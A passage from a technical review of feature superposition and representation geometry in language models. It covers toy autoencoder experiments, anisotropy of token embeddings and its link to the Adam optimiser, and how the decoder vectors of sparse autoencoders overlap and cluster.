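| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | Both signs | 3/8 |

As sparsity increased, the average number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly, staying at one half over a wide range in which the models used antipodal pairs. Such pairs are the densest packing without any positive overlap.

In the 30-dimensional models, the features split into small groups, each occupying a few dimensions orthogonal to those of the other groups. A feature therefore interfered strongly with a few others and not at all with the rest. This makes it less likely that several active features disturb the same readout.

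The exact shapes may not carry over to other networks. Elhage and colleagues thought them in some ways "too elegant to be true" and probably in part a quirk of their model. In the two-dimensional experiments where they varied one feature's sparsity, they had to train each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss, because training often got stuck in a worse arrangement. Scherlis and colleagues used a quadratic loss without a ReLU. Features in their model still shared dimensions, but in cases where the ReLU model forms small groups, they tended to form one large group in which all the features overlap.

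### Frequent and rare features

Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the model stopped representing it and arranged the others as two antipodal pairs.

Liu and colleagues studied uneven frequencies on a larger scale. Most of their runs used 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions, with an average of one feature active per input. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, and they varied α from 0, where all features are equally common, to 2, where the first is a million times as common as the last. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights during training. The model represented roughly as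 many features as it had dimensions when weight decay had a large positive value, and all the features when it had a negative value, which pushes every vector towards length 1.

In the negative runs, the vector lengths formed two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below. The longer vectors mostly belonged to frequent features. There were about d²/2 of them (or all 1,000 when d was large enough), close to the largest number that can form an equiangular tight frame. Their mean squared overlap was close to the square of the Welch bound.

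That match is weak evidence of careful packing, because the square of the Welch bound is close to 1/d, the value for random vectors. For d²/2 vectors, or 1,000 if that is fewer, it is only about 5 to 20% lower, depending on d. The spread of the overlaps is more informative, because overlaps are all the same size in an equiangular tight frame but vary among random vectors. Liu and colleagues found that the variance of the absolute overlaps was usually much smaller than for random vectors, especially when all features were about equally common, so training had not left the vectors arranged at random. When α was large, the variance could exceed the random value, which they attribute to the most common features taking up more room than the others.

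As a result, the rare features all had mean squared overlaps above 1/d, and some of these overlaps were close to 1 and hardly fell as the dimension grew. This crowding does little harm on average, because each rare feature seldom matters, and two seldom matter for the same input. But an average over all features can hide the large difference between the rare features and the others.

The overlaps of the frequent features also determined the whole model's error, unless feature frequencies were very uneven. Their squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension, so doubling d halved the loss. The loss also rose roughly in proportion to the average number of active features.

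This model and the earlier one can reach the same mean squared overlap in different ways. In the small groups of Elhage and colleagues, most overlaps are zero and a few are large, whereas nearly all overlaps among the frequent features of Liu and colleagues are similar in size. The negative weight decay may contribute to the difference, since it forces the model to represent features it might otherwise drop. Ordinary language model training includes no such force, and Liu and colleagues leave open why language models still end up in superposition.

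### Overlap that helps

In the experiments so far, features occurred independently, so crosstalk carried no information about the feature it disturbed. Features of real text are correlated, and Elhage and colleagues tested some simple cases of correlation. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, where their crosstalk is negative and the ReLU removes it. Features that always occurred together became orthogonal if there was room. For example, with two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, the features in each set were nearly orthogonal to one another and overlapped only with features in the other set. With less room, features that occurred together pointed in similar directions, and in the tightest cases they merged into one.

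Similar directions can help when features appear together. Suppose two words always appear together with strength 1, and the model has one dimension for them. If both have the vector 0.71, whose square is 0.5, then h = 1.41 and each readout is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Half of each readout comes from the word itself and half from the other word. The second half is crosstalk by definition, but without it the readout would be 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement would fail if only one of the words appeared, because both readouts would then be 0.5.

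*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) generalises this. If correlations confine the strengths of N features to a d-dimensional subspace, with d < N, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct every strength exactly. Feature i contributes |wᵢ|²fᵢ to its own reconstruction, and crosstalk from the other features supplies the remaining (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ. Real data fit such a subspace only approximately, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of the resulting error.

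To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a data set from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They treated each of the 10,000 most frequent words as a feature, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each sample records only which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so the true features are known but have the correlations of real text. They trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million samples and used 180,000 for validation.

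For example, when "Christmas" was the only active word, the model reconstructed it with a strength of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", other words, such as "December" and "day", brought the estimate closer to 1. When all twelve months were present without "Christmas", their contributions almost cancelled. When related words appeared without it, the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false detection.

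Rarer words depended on their context even more. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames were almost unreadable on their own, yet the model explained more than half of their variance in real samples. Such a readout is partly a guess from the other words, so although it is right more often than not, it is not an independent detection of the word. Prieto and colleagues also found that words whose variance the model explained poorly (less than 30%) still formed clusters by meaning, so finding a feature near related ones does not show that the model can read it well.

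The months formed a circle in calendar order, matching the pattern of their correlations in the text, where January appears with December and February more often than with August. No two months were orthogonal, but a linear decoder trained on the months explained 98% of their variance. These overlaps would look like harmful interference to anyone who compared them only with random vectors.

Circles can also arise from the way a network calculates. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with no correlations between the inputs. Its number vectors formed circles because it calculated with the sine and cosine of an angle. Two vectors with similar coordinates on such a circle overlap because they share a property, and this overlap need not involve superposition.

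### When filtering takes over

The number of dimensions matters most to how features are arranged. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations were circular, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder placed the features in a circle, as a linear one did. With six to ten, it placed them in antipodal pairs instead and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, every feature had its own orthogonal direction. In the Wikipedia data, clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800.

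Weight decay favours helpful overlap because it penalises long vectors. Filtering requires each represented feature to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If the model instead uses the correlations as a linear autoencoder would, they add up to only the number of dimensions, d. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 with filtering and 800 with the correlations. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay at 800 dimensions, the clusters reappeared. They used ordinary positive weight decay, whereas Liu and colleagues used negative weight decay to force all features into the space.

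Filtering dominates when features are sparse and weakly correlated and there is enough space to keep them apart. The same model can filter interference for some features and use helpful overlaps for others. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others reached this level only with a nonlinear decoder. The 522 may include words without helpful overlaps, since a frequent word with a nearly orthogonal direction would also pass the linear test. Prieto and colleagues give no complete rule for which mechanism dominates.

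### What to look for in a language model

If language models filter crosstalk in this way, the components that read features should have negative biases or some equivalent threshold. The threshold should be larger where there is more crosstalk, and disturbances below it should have no effect. Random crosstalk grows in proportion to √k, where k is the number of active features, so a threshold that works for k = 50 would have to be several times larger than one for k = 1.

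The overlaps should differ from random ones in ways that their average does not show. The mean overlap among N unit vectors is at least −1/(N − 1), because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative, and this bound is practically zero for a large dictionary. If training favours negative overlaps, each feature can therefore have only a few strongly negative ones, balanced by many weakly positive ones. Random overlaps have no such asymmetry. If training instead resembles the experiments of Liu and colleagues, frequent features should have unusually uniform overlaps, and rare features should be crowded.

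Correlations between features should produce a third pattern, in which features that occur together have positive overlaps well above chance. A positive overlap alone could be useful or noise, so a researcher would have to compare the overlaps with how often the features occur together, and then check whether removing the crosstalk makes the readout better or worse.

Some of these predictions depend on properties of the toy models that language models lack. The autoencoders must reconstruct every feature, with errors weighted at most by the feature's importance, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token, so errors that don't affect its prediction aren't penalized. The autoencoders also read each feature along the same vector that writes it, which a transformer need not do. Prieto and colleagues suggest studying separate reading vectors in future work.

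In the toy models, every readout passes through a ReLU. In a transformer, attention heads read the residual stream through linear maps without a threshold, so a strongly negative overlap could disturb them as much as a positive one. An antipodal pair that causes almost no error in the autoencoder could therefore cause a large one in a transformer. A transformer's later layers can also correct or amplify an error, while the autoencoder has only one step. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had already appeared in a passage, which is much closer to reconstruction than to ordinary language modelling.

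## Embedding and unembedding vectors

Every token in a language model's vocabulary has an embedding vector at the input and an unembedding vector at the output. Both can be read directly from the weights, without a trained dictionary or labelled texts, so overlaps between these vectors cannot be an artefact of a fitting method.

Under weight tying, a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) lists GPT-2, RoBERTa, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models as tied. Pythia, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3, the larger Llama 3 models and the Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters have two separate matrices, which can differ greatly. In the untied version of OLMo-1B, the mean overlap between a token's embedding vector and its own unembedding vector is 0.012, and the best possible rotation of one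 matrix onto the other raises it only to 0.44. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) points out that the same direction can then stand for different tokens, depending on which matrix one uses to interpret it. Overlaps between vectors in one matrix are therefore poor evidence about overlaps in the other.

### Tokens as stand-ins for features

Treating each token as a feature is reasonable in the output layer, because the model has to give each token its own score. But a token such as "queen" also has many properties, including being a noun, female and royal. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) projects the vectors of 301 words onto 28 semantic directions and compares the results with human ratings, which makes sense only if one vector carries many properties. Luisto likewise suggests that most embedding vectors are combinations of a model's main directions.

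If so, overlapping token vectors need not mean overlapping features. Suppose a model had only 768 features, all orthogonal, and built each token's vector by adding two of them. It could represent 294,528 different tokens this way, almost six times GPT-2's vocabulary. Two tokens would have an overlap of 0.5 if they shared a feature and 0 if they did not. Their mean squared overlap would be 0.0013, the same as for random vectors in 768 dimensions. The token vectors would overlap, but the token present could still be identified with a threshold. The tokens would therefore be in superposition even though the features were not.

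Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the basic features of language. They conclude that language models are in strong superposition because there are far more tokens than dimensions and no token's unembedding vector has a length near zero. The invented model meets both conditions. It also shows why the definition used by Shi and colleagues, which requires features to be recoverable as well as overlapping, still depends on what one counts as a feature.

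### Overlaps in GPT-2 and RoBERTa

Luisto calculated the overlap between every pair of embedding vectors in 13 models, most released between 2018 and 2020. The table shows the results for four of these models, and the last column gives 1/√d, the value for random vectors.

| Model | d | Mean overlap | Standard deviation | Random standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
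| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.309 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| RoBERTa base | 768 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| RoBERTa large | 1,024 | 0.324 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

In GPT-2 small, the mean overlap between token vectors is five standard deviations above zero, so almost no two tokens are orthogonal or point in opposite directions. Half of all pairs have overlaps between 0.235 and 0.302. The spread around the mean is only 1.5 times the value for random vectors. GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa base have the same ratio, so GPT-2 differs from RoBERTa base in its mean overlap.

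The means range from 0.02 to 0.53 across all 13 models and do not depend on width in any simple way. The wider of the two RoBERTa models has a mean 14 times as large as the other's.

### The trend with width

Liu and colleagues measured overlaps in four model families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2. They scaled every row of each model's output matrix to length 1 and calculated the absolute overlap between all pairs of rows. They report that the mean squared overlap roughly follows 1/d, and argue that this explains why language models' loss also falls roughly as 1/d. They describe the overlap data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

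Luisto's figures can be used to check this claim. Luisto measured the input matrix and Liu and colleagues measured the output matrix, but GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both. Squaring the overlaps removes their signs, so it doesn't matter that only Liu and colleagues took absolute values. Their method should therefore give the same mean squared overlaps as Luisto's, which are 0.270² + 0.054² = 0.076 for GPT-2 small and 0.098 for GPT-2 medium.

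These values are about 58 times the random level of 1/d for GPT-2 small, where 1/d is 0.0013, and about 100 times for GPT-2 medium, where it is 0.0010. The trend between the two models contradicts the claim, since the mean squared overlap rises by 29% from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium while 1/d falls by 25%. The size of the values alone would not contradict it, because a mean squared overlap of 58/d in every model would still fall in proportion to 1/d.

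These two models show that overlaps can roughly follow 1/d while being far from those of random vectors, and that the trend can fail between neighbouring sizes. They cannot refute a rough trend across four families, whose widths differ far more than theirs. In GPT-2 small, 96% of the mean squared overlap comes from the square of the mean overlap, so this statistic almost entirely measures the tokens' tendency to point the same way. If that tendency is as erratic in other families as in RoBERTa, it could also explain much of the noise in the trend.

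### The shared component

A positive mean arises if all the token vectors have a component in common. *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on a language model that generates text by gradually removing noise, gives a simple version of this. Let each token's direction be

uⱼ = √ρ c + √(1 − ρ) vⱼ,

where c is a unit vector common to all tokens, vⱼ is a unit vector orthogonal to c that is specific to token j, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The overlap between two tokens is then

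uᵢ · uⱼ = ρ + (1 − ρ) vᵢ · vⱼ.

If the token-specific parts have a mean overlap of zero, the mean of all the overlaps is ρ. That mean is about 0.27 for GPT-2 small, so ρ is about 0.27 and every token's unit vector has a component of √0.27 ≈ 0.52 along the same direction.

Subtracting ρ from each overlap and dividing by 1 − ρ gives the overlap between the specific parts. In GPT-2 small, these overlaps would have a standard deviation of 0.0537/0.73, or about 0.07, which is twice the random value. This figure is estimated from Luisto's published mean and standard deviation, not measured on centred vectors. It is probably an upper limit, since tokens may contain different amounts of the shared component, which would account for part of the original spread.

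The same calculation for GPT-2 medium also gives about 0.07, or 2.2 times the random value. The mean squared overlaps become 0.0054 for GPT-2 small and 0.0046 for GPT-2 medium. These are between four and five times 1/d, down from 58 and 100 times. They now fall with width, as Liu and colleagues would predict, but by 14% instead of the predicted 25%. The remaining overlap in GPT-2 small corresponds to an effective dimension of about 185.

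Most of the overlap between GPT-2's unembedding vectors comes from a component they all share. This component does not affect the predicted probabilities, so it causes no interference between tokens. On the input side, it adds roughly the same vector at every position, like a constant bias. It affects a later readout only if that readout is sensitive to its direction, and even then the effect hardly depends on the token.

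For this reason, the mean overlap can be a misleading measure of anisotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports the objection that isotropy is about how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions, which does not change when all the vectors are shifted equally. The paper therefore also uses IsoScore, which is unaffected by such a shift. In GPT-2, the mean overlap reflects the shift, while the spread that remains after centring better indicates how unevenly the tokens are distributed in the space.

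### Where the shared component comes from

Researchers knew about this shift before GPT-2. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) traces the discovery to Mu and Viswanath, who found in 2018 that word vectors had a large common mean and a few dominant directions, which reflected word frequency more than meaning. Subtracting the mean and removing those directions improved results on language tasks. In 2019, Ethayarajh found anisotropy in the activations of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. That same year, Gao and colleagues described a similar problem, which they called representation degeneration, in the token vectors of text-generating models.

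One explanation is based on the training loss. Let h be the final activation and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to token i. A step of gradient descent moves the correct token's vector towards h, in proportion to 1 − pᵢ, and every other token's vector away from h, in proportion to pᵢ. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all its updates push its vector away from the current h. Biś and colleagues called this the "common enemy effect" in 2021. They also found that the token vectors are almost isotropic around their mean.

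*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the push on the correct token exactly balances the pushes on all the others. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 and the first is correct, their vectors move by 0.4h, −0.39h and −0.01h, multiplied by the learning rate. These movements add up to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the mean of the vectors.

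Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. Adam therefore enlarges a token's updates about ten times as much as those of a token 100 times more common. If the third token in the example is 100 times rarer than the other two, its vector moves by −0.1h instead of −0.01h. The three updates then sum to −0.09h, so the mean of the vectors shifts.

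To test this explanation, they changed Adam so that all token vectors used the same average, and called the result Coupled Adam. They trained GPT-2-type models with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of text, three times for each combination. The length of the mean vector was 63% to 82% of the token vectors' average length with standard Adam, and 1% to 3% with Coupled Adam. If all the vectors had equal lengths, these ratios would correspond to mean overlaps of 0.40 to 0.67 with standard Adam and at most 0.001 with Coupled Adam.

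This is strong evidence that the optimiser causes the shift, since nothing else differed between the models. It also counts against an explanation by Liu and colleagues, who expect a small positive mean because one context often allows several continuations. For example, both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", which draws their vectors together. The models trained with Coupled Adam learned from the same text but had almost no shared component, although such effects may well bring related tokens closer.

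The models also performed well without the shift. When trained on 20 billion tokens, they had slightly lower loss with Coupled Adam at all three sizes, for example 2.97 instead of 3.03 for the smallest. The correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and human judgements of word similarity rose from at most 0.05 to nearly 0.6. Part of that improvement may come from removing the shared component, which distorts cosine similarities between vectors of different lengths.

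### Larger and newer models

Newer models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices have much smaller mean overlaps between their embedding vectors. *LLaCO* compared 4,096 random tokens with the rest of the vocabulary in each of eight models, and Shravan measured six. Neither centred the vectors before computing the means given here.

| Model | d | Input and output matrix | Mean overlap | Random standard deviation | Source |
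|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | Shared | 0.45 | 0.042 | Shravan |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | Shared | 0.06 | 0.029 | Shravan |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | Shared | 0.13 | 0.022 | Shravan |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | Separate | 0.016 | 0.016 | *LLaCO* |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | Separate | 0.017 | 0.016 | *LLaCO* |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Separate | 0.02 | 0.014 | Shravan |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | Separate | 0.01 | 0.012 | Shravan |

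The standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are 0.020 and 0.021, about 1.3 times the random value. Both models' mean squared overlaps are about three times 1/d, compared with 58 times for GPT-2 small.

Shravan attributes the high mean overlap in SmolLM2 to its small size and limited training. Size may matter, but by Shravan's figures Gemma-3-1B was trained on the same amount of text, 2 trillion tokens, and its mean overlap is only 0.06. Shravan also says GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times more anisotropy than most of the others, because its mean vector has a length of 22. That length is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of the token vectors. The mean overlap in GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.05, which suggests that all its token vectors are long.

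The table is weak evidence that separate matrices remove the shared component, because the models with separate matrices are also the larger ones, and RoBERTa base has a mean of 0.02 even though it uses one matrix for both input and output. Lopardo and colleagues provide better evidence by examining how the matrices change during training. In a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient on the shared matrix came from the output side during the first 1,000 steps. The finished matrix resembled an untied model's output matrix (a mean cosine of 0.72 after a linear alignment) more than its input matrix (0.53). The mechanism that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk describe acts through these output gradients, so it would shift a tied matrix but not a separate input matrix.

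Overlaps in separate input matrices may be low because these matrices have not moved far from their random starting values. After 20,000 training steps, the input vectors of the untied OLMo-1B still had a mean cosine of 0.87 with their initial values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. This is early in training, and the input vectors may have moved further by the end. But nearly random overlaps in a matrix that has stayed close to its random starting values are weak evidence that training favours near-orthogonality.

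The figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B describe only the input embeddings, so they also don't show how much the models' unembedding vectors overlap. Liu and colleagues measured output matrices, including Pythia's, but their mean squared overlaps combine the shift and the spread into one number. It would be more informative to centre the output vectors of large untied models and then measure their spread.

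### Close neighbours

An average does not show the small number of large overlaps. In Qwen3-8B, about 99.9% of token pairs have an overlap of at most 0.1 in absolute value. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero for random vectors, so they would almost never exceed it. The other 0.09% of pairs do, which means each token has on average about 130 others with which it overlaps more than chance could explain.

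The nearest neighbours differ even more from chance. Among 130,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a vector's largest overlap with any other would typically be about 0.07. *LLaCO* found averages of 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each token in Llama-3.1-8B has, on average, 1.8 neighbours with an overlap above 0.3. Subtracting the mean would hardly change these figures, because the shared component in both models is so small.

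Many of these neighbours are spellings of the same word. Shravan took 20 English words, centred the embedding vectors and found each word's five nearest neighbours in six models. For "run" in DeepSeek-V3, all five were versions of "run" that differed only in capitalisation, spacing or punctuation. "Running", "runner" and "ran" were not among them. Across all words and models, such variants made up 46% of the neighbours, and about two thirds after Shravan excluded two groups of words in which shared word pieces distorted the results. Random vectors of the same size produced practically none.

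An overlap between "run" and "Run" is better understood as a shared property than as interference, because the tokens mean almost the same thing and a later component that detects the verb should respond to both. Harmful interference would be an overlap between unrelated tokens, and in the larger models most of those overlaps are close to what would be expected by chance.

These findings about token vectors don't apply to the activations inside the model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines of 0.99 or more between random pairs of activations in some layers of OPT and Qwen3 models. In both families, the average rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last two. A model whose token vectors have a mean overlap of 0.02 can therefore have layers where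 nearly all activations point in almost the same direction.

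## Decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders

A token vector combines many properties, so overlaps between token vectors are weak evidence about individual features. Overlaps between the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are better evidence, because each vector ideally represents one property of text. However, these overlaps depend on the SAE's size, sparsity setting and training text as well as on the model. Most pairs of decoder vectors appear to overlap about as little as random vectors do, but some vectors have neighbours far closer than chance would predict. Researchers disagree about how much of this closeness comes from the model.

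### Most pairs of latents

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) analysed an SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) worked with text embeddings from an OpenAI model, each a single vector summarising a whole passage. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs, including one for the language model Pythia-160M. The table shows the overlaps that isotropic random vectors would have in these cases. A JumpReLU latent outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents on each input.

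| SAE | Type | d | N | Random standard deviation | Random nearest neighbour | Largest random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Text embeddings | TopK | 1,536 | 9,216 | 0.026 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 768 | 65,536 | 0.036 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues compared the Gemma decoder vectors with an isotropic Gaussian sample and found them less evenly spread. At layer 12, the i-th largest eigenvalue of the decoder vectors' covariance matrix was roughly proportional to i^(−0.47), so the largest was about nine times the hundredth. The decline was slower at layers 0 and 24, where the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25. The eigenvalues of the model's activations fell more slowly than those of the decoder vectors, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

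If an exponent of −0.47 applied to all 2,304 dimensions, the effective dimension would be about 1,200, and the root-mean-square overlap would rise only modestly, from 0.021 to 0.029. Most pairs of latents would still be close to orthogonal. This estimate is rough, because Li and colleagues fitted only the 100 largest eigenvalues, and because a covariance matrix omits any component that all the vectors share.

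### The closest pairs

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, tested the largest overlap in a dictionary. They derived a limit on it by applying the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to N orthogonal unit vectors. In their version, the map into d dimensions changes every squared distance by at most a fraction δ = √(20 ln N / d). Two unit vectors with an overlap of μ have a squared distance of 2 − 2μ, so if the mapped vectors still have length 1, their overlaps are at most δ.

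Lee and colleagues report that the decoders of pretrained SAEs often exceed this limit, which is about 2.2 times the earlier estimate for random vectors, √(4 ln N / d). For 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions, the limit is 0.51, whereas the largest overlap between random vectors is typically 0.21. For the Gemma dictionary in the table, the two figures are 0.29 and 0.12. A dictionary that exceeds the limit must therefore contain at least one pair of vectors that is much too close to be a coincidence.

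Lee and colleagues conclude that such decoders may be highly unreliable because the space has room for better-separated vectors, but this conclusion doesn't follow. One near-duplicate pair out of 302 million is enough to fail the test, even if all the other pairs are nearly orthogonal. The lemma also shows only that a well-separated set of vectors exists, not that a model must use one. For example, if a model's directions for Monday and Tuesday overlapped by 0.6, an accurate dictionary would fail the test.

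They also propose a test that uses the latents' activity on real text. If an SAE with unit decoder vectors reconstructs an activation h exactly, and its constant term is zero, then

|h|² = Σ fᵢ² + Σ fᵢfⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the second sum runs over ordered pairs of different latents. Comparing the squared length of the activation with the total squared strength of the latents therefore measures the overlap between latents that are active together. If the activation is longer, these overlaps are positive on balance. Lee and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on the largest overlap μ in the dictionary:

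μ ≥ | |h|² − Σ fᵢ² | / ((N − 1) Σ fᵢ²).

The bound varied considerably between passages when calculated for 1,000 passages in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. It is very loose because it allows for all N latents to be active. If only k are active, the same argument gives k − 1 in place of N − 1. When the total squared strength is twice the squared length of the activation, N is 24,576 and k is 50, the published formula gives 0.00002 and the tighter one gives 0.01. Both are far below the largest overlap expected by chance. SAE reconstruction error can also make the two lengths differ, so the test does not isolate overlap.

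Zhang and Wang counted the pairs of latents with overlaps above 0.7, which they call redundant. For random vectors in 768 dimensions, such an overlap is more than 19 standard deviations from zero. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total strength on an input. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as latents overall, and this ratio exceeded 1 in 71.5% of SAEs.

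This differs from what the toy models of Liu and colleagues would suggest, since frequent features in those models had unusually uniform overlaps and rare ones were crowded. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because dominance depends on strength as well as frequency. An SAE can also reduce its error by assigning several latents to one important direction, which would make the dictionary crowded where the model's own feature directions are not.

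### Clusters of related latents

Latents whose decoder vectors point in similar directions often have related meanings. Li and colleagues note that this pattern appeared in two-dimensional maps of decoder vectors made by Bricken and colleagues, who applied SAEs to a small one-layer transformer in 2023, and by Templeton and colleagues. Zhang and Wang compared automatically written descriptions of latents and found that pairs with higher decoder overlaps tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

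Li and colleagues asked whether latents that are active in the same texts also have similar decoder vectors. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which latents were active in each block of 256 tokens. They grouped latents that tended to be active in the same blocks, without using the decoder vectors. When they made two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A third group separated short messages and dialogue from scientific papers.

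The agreement between these groups and groups based on decoder overlap was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A linear classifier also predicted a latent's group from its decoder vector, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random vectors. With 16,000 latents, however, even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from chance, so these figures show that the relation exists but not that it is strong.

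Li and colleagues also compared the decoder vectors with a Gaussian distribution of the same covariance. They estimated the entropy of the vectors, which is lower when points bunch together, and subtracted it from the entropy of the Gaussian. They conclude that the vectors are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, but they report that this difference is smaller there, which by their definition means less clustering. Their printed formula for the Gaussian entropy also omits a factor of one half from the eigenvalue term. The comparison is the right kind of test for structure beyond anisotropy, but these problems make the result hard to rely on.

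Li and colleagues also looked for finer structure by searching for groups of four latents that form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" would if the same vector always turned a male word into its female counterpart. They found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, unrelated properties such as word length distorted these shapes, and removing their influence made the parallelograms clearer. Decoder vectors could have a similar problem, but Li and colleagues showed the improvement only on activations.

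O'Neill and colleagues found a clearer difference between which latents are active together and which have similar decoder vectors. They trained SAEs on the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers, and grouped latents into families with one general latent and several specific ones. Latents in the same family were active together about two to eight times as strongly as latents in different families. But they found no meaningful blocks when they rearranged the decoder matrix to bring similar latents together. Their families were small and their texts came from two narrow fields, whereas Li and colleagues looked for two or three groups across a general dictionary. Decoder geometry may therefore follow broad topics better than narrow ones.

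A nearest neighbour can also be unrelated. O'Neill and colleagues matched each latent in a larger SAE with the closest one in a smaller SAE. Latents for "Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models" (a model of the universe) and "Lyman break galaxies" (a kind of galaxy) both matched one for "luminous blue variables" (a kind of star), although their directions were highly dissimilar. They suspect that the latents matched because of their similar abbreviations (LTB, LBG and LBV). Every vector has a nearest neighbour, so a match has to be judged by the size of the overlap.

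### Whether the arrangement needs its own explanation

Superposition explains why features overlap, but not why related features overlap most. The directions for the weekdays lie on a circle in order, and related latents form neighbourhoods. If a model only needed to fit many sparse features into a few dimensions, it would have to limit the total interference each feature received, but it wouldn't matter which features caused it. Swapping the direction for Monday with that of an equally common and equally strong feature, such as one for French recipes, would then make no difference. A complete list of a model's features and the texts that activate them would therefore omit how the features' directions are arranged, which the model may use.

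Adding every pairwise overlap to the list would restore this information, because the overlaps determine the vectors up to a rotation or reflection of the space. For the Gemma dictionary, this would mean adding 134 million numbers, which would describe the arrangement without explaining it. Correlations between features better explain some of the arrangement, such as the circle of months in the toy models of Prieto and colleagues. But the same correlations led to different arrangements depending on the space available, so a theory based on correlations would still have to predict which overlaps training produces.

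The circles may also be unusual, because they suit calculations that wrap around. Engels and colleagues found them by clustering latents with similar decoder vectors, and most of the other clusters they inspected had no obvious shape. Shapes like the circles may be rare, or they may be hard to recognise in the flat plots the researchers examined.

Clusters could appear even if the model didn't use individual feature directions. Suppose a model placed passages in a space so that the distance between them reflected their difference in meaning. Passages about boats would be close together, and so would passages about blue things. An SAE could learn a latent for each group, and related groups would have similar decoder vectors. These latents would show that the space is organised by meaning, but not that later layers read the latents' directions. The clusters are therefore good evidence that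 the arrangement isn't arbitrary, but they don't show which other explanation is correct.

### Encoder vectors and close neighbours

An SAE's encoder can reduce the crosstalk from overlapping decoder vectors in the same way as the separate reading vectors for "cat" and "happy" did. If decoder vectors w₁ and w₂ overlap by c, reading along w₁ − c w₂ ignores the second latent completely, and the cosine between this reading vector and w₁ is

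√(1 − c²).

For c = 0.5, this is 0.87. The closer the neighbour, the larger the angle has to be between the encoder vector and its own decoder vector.

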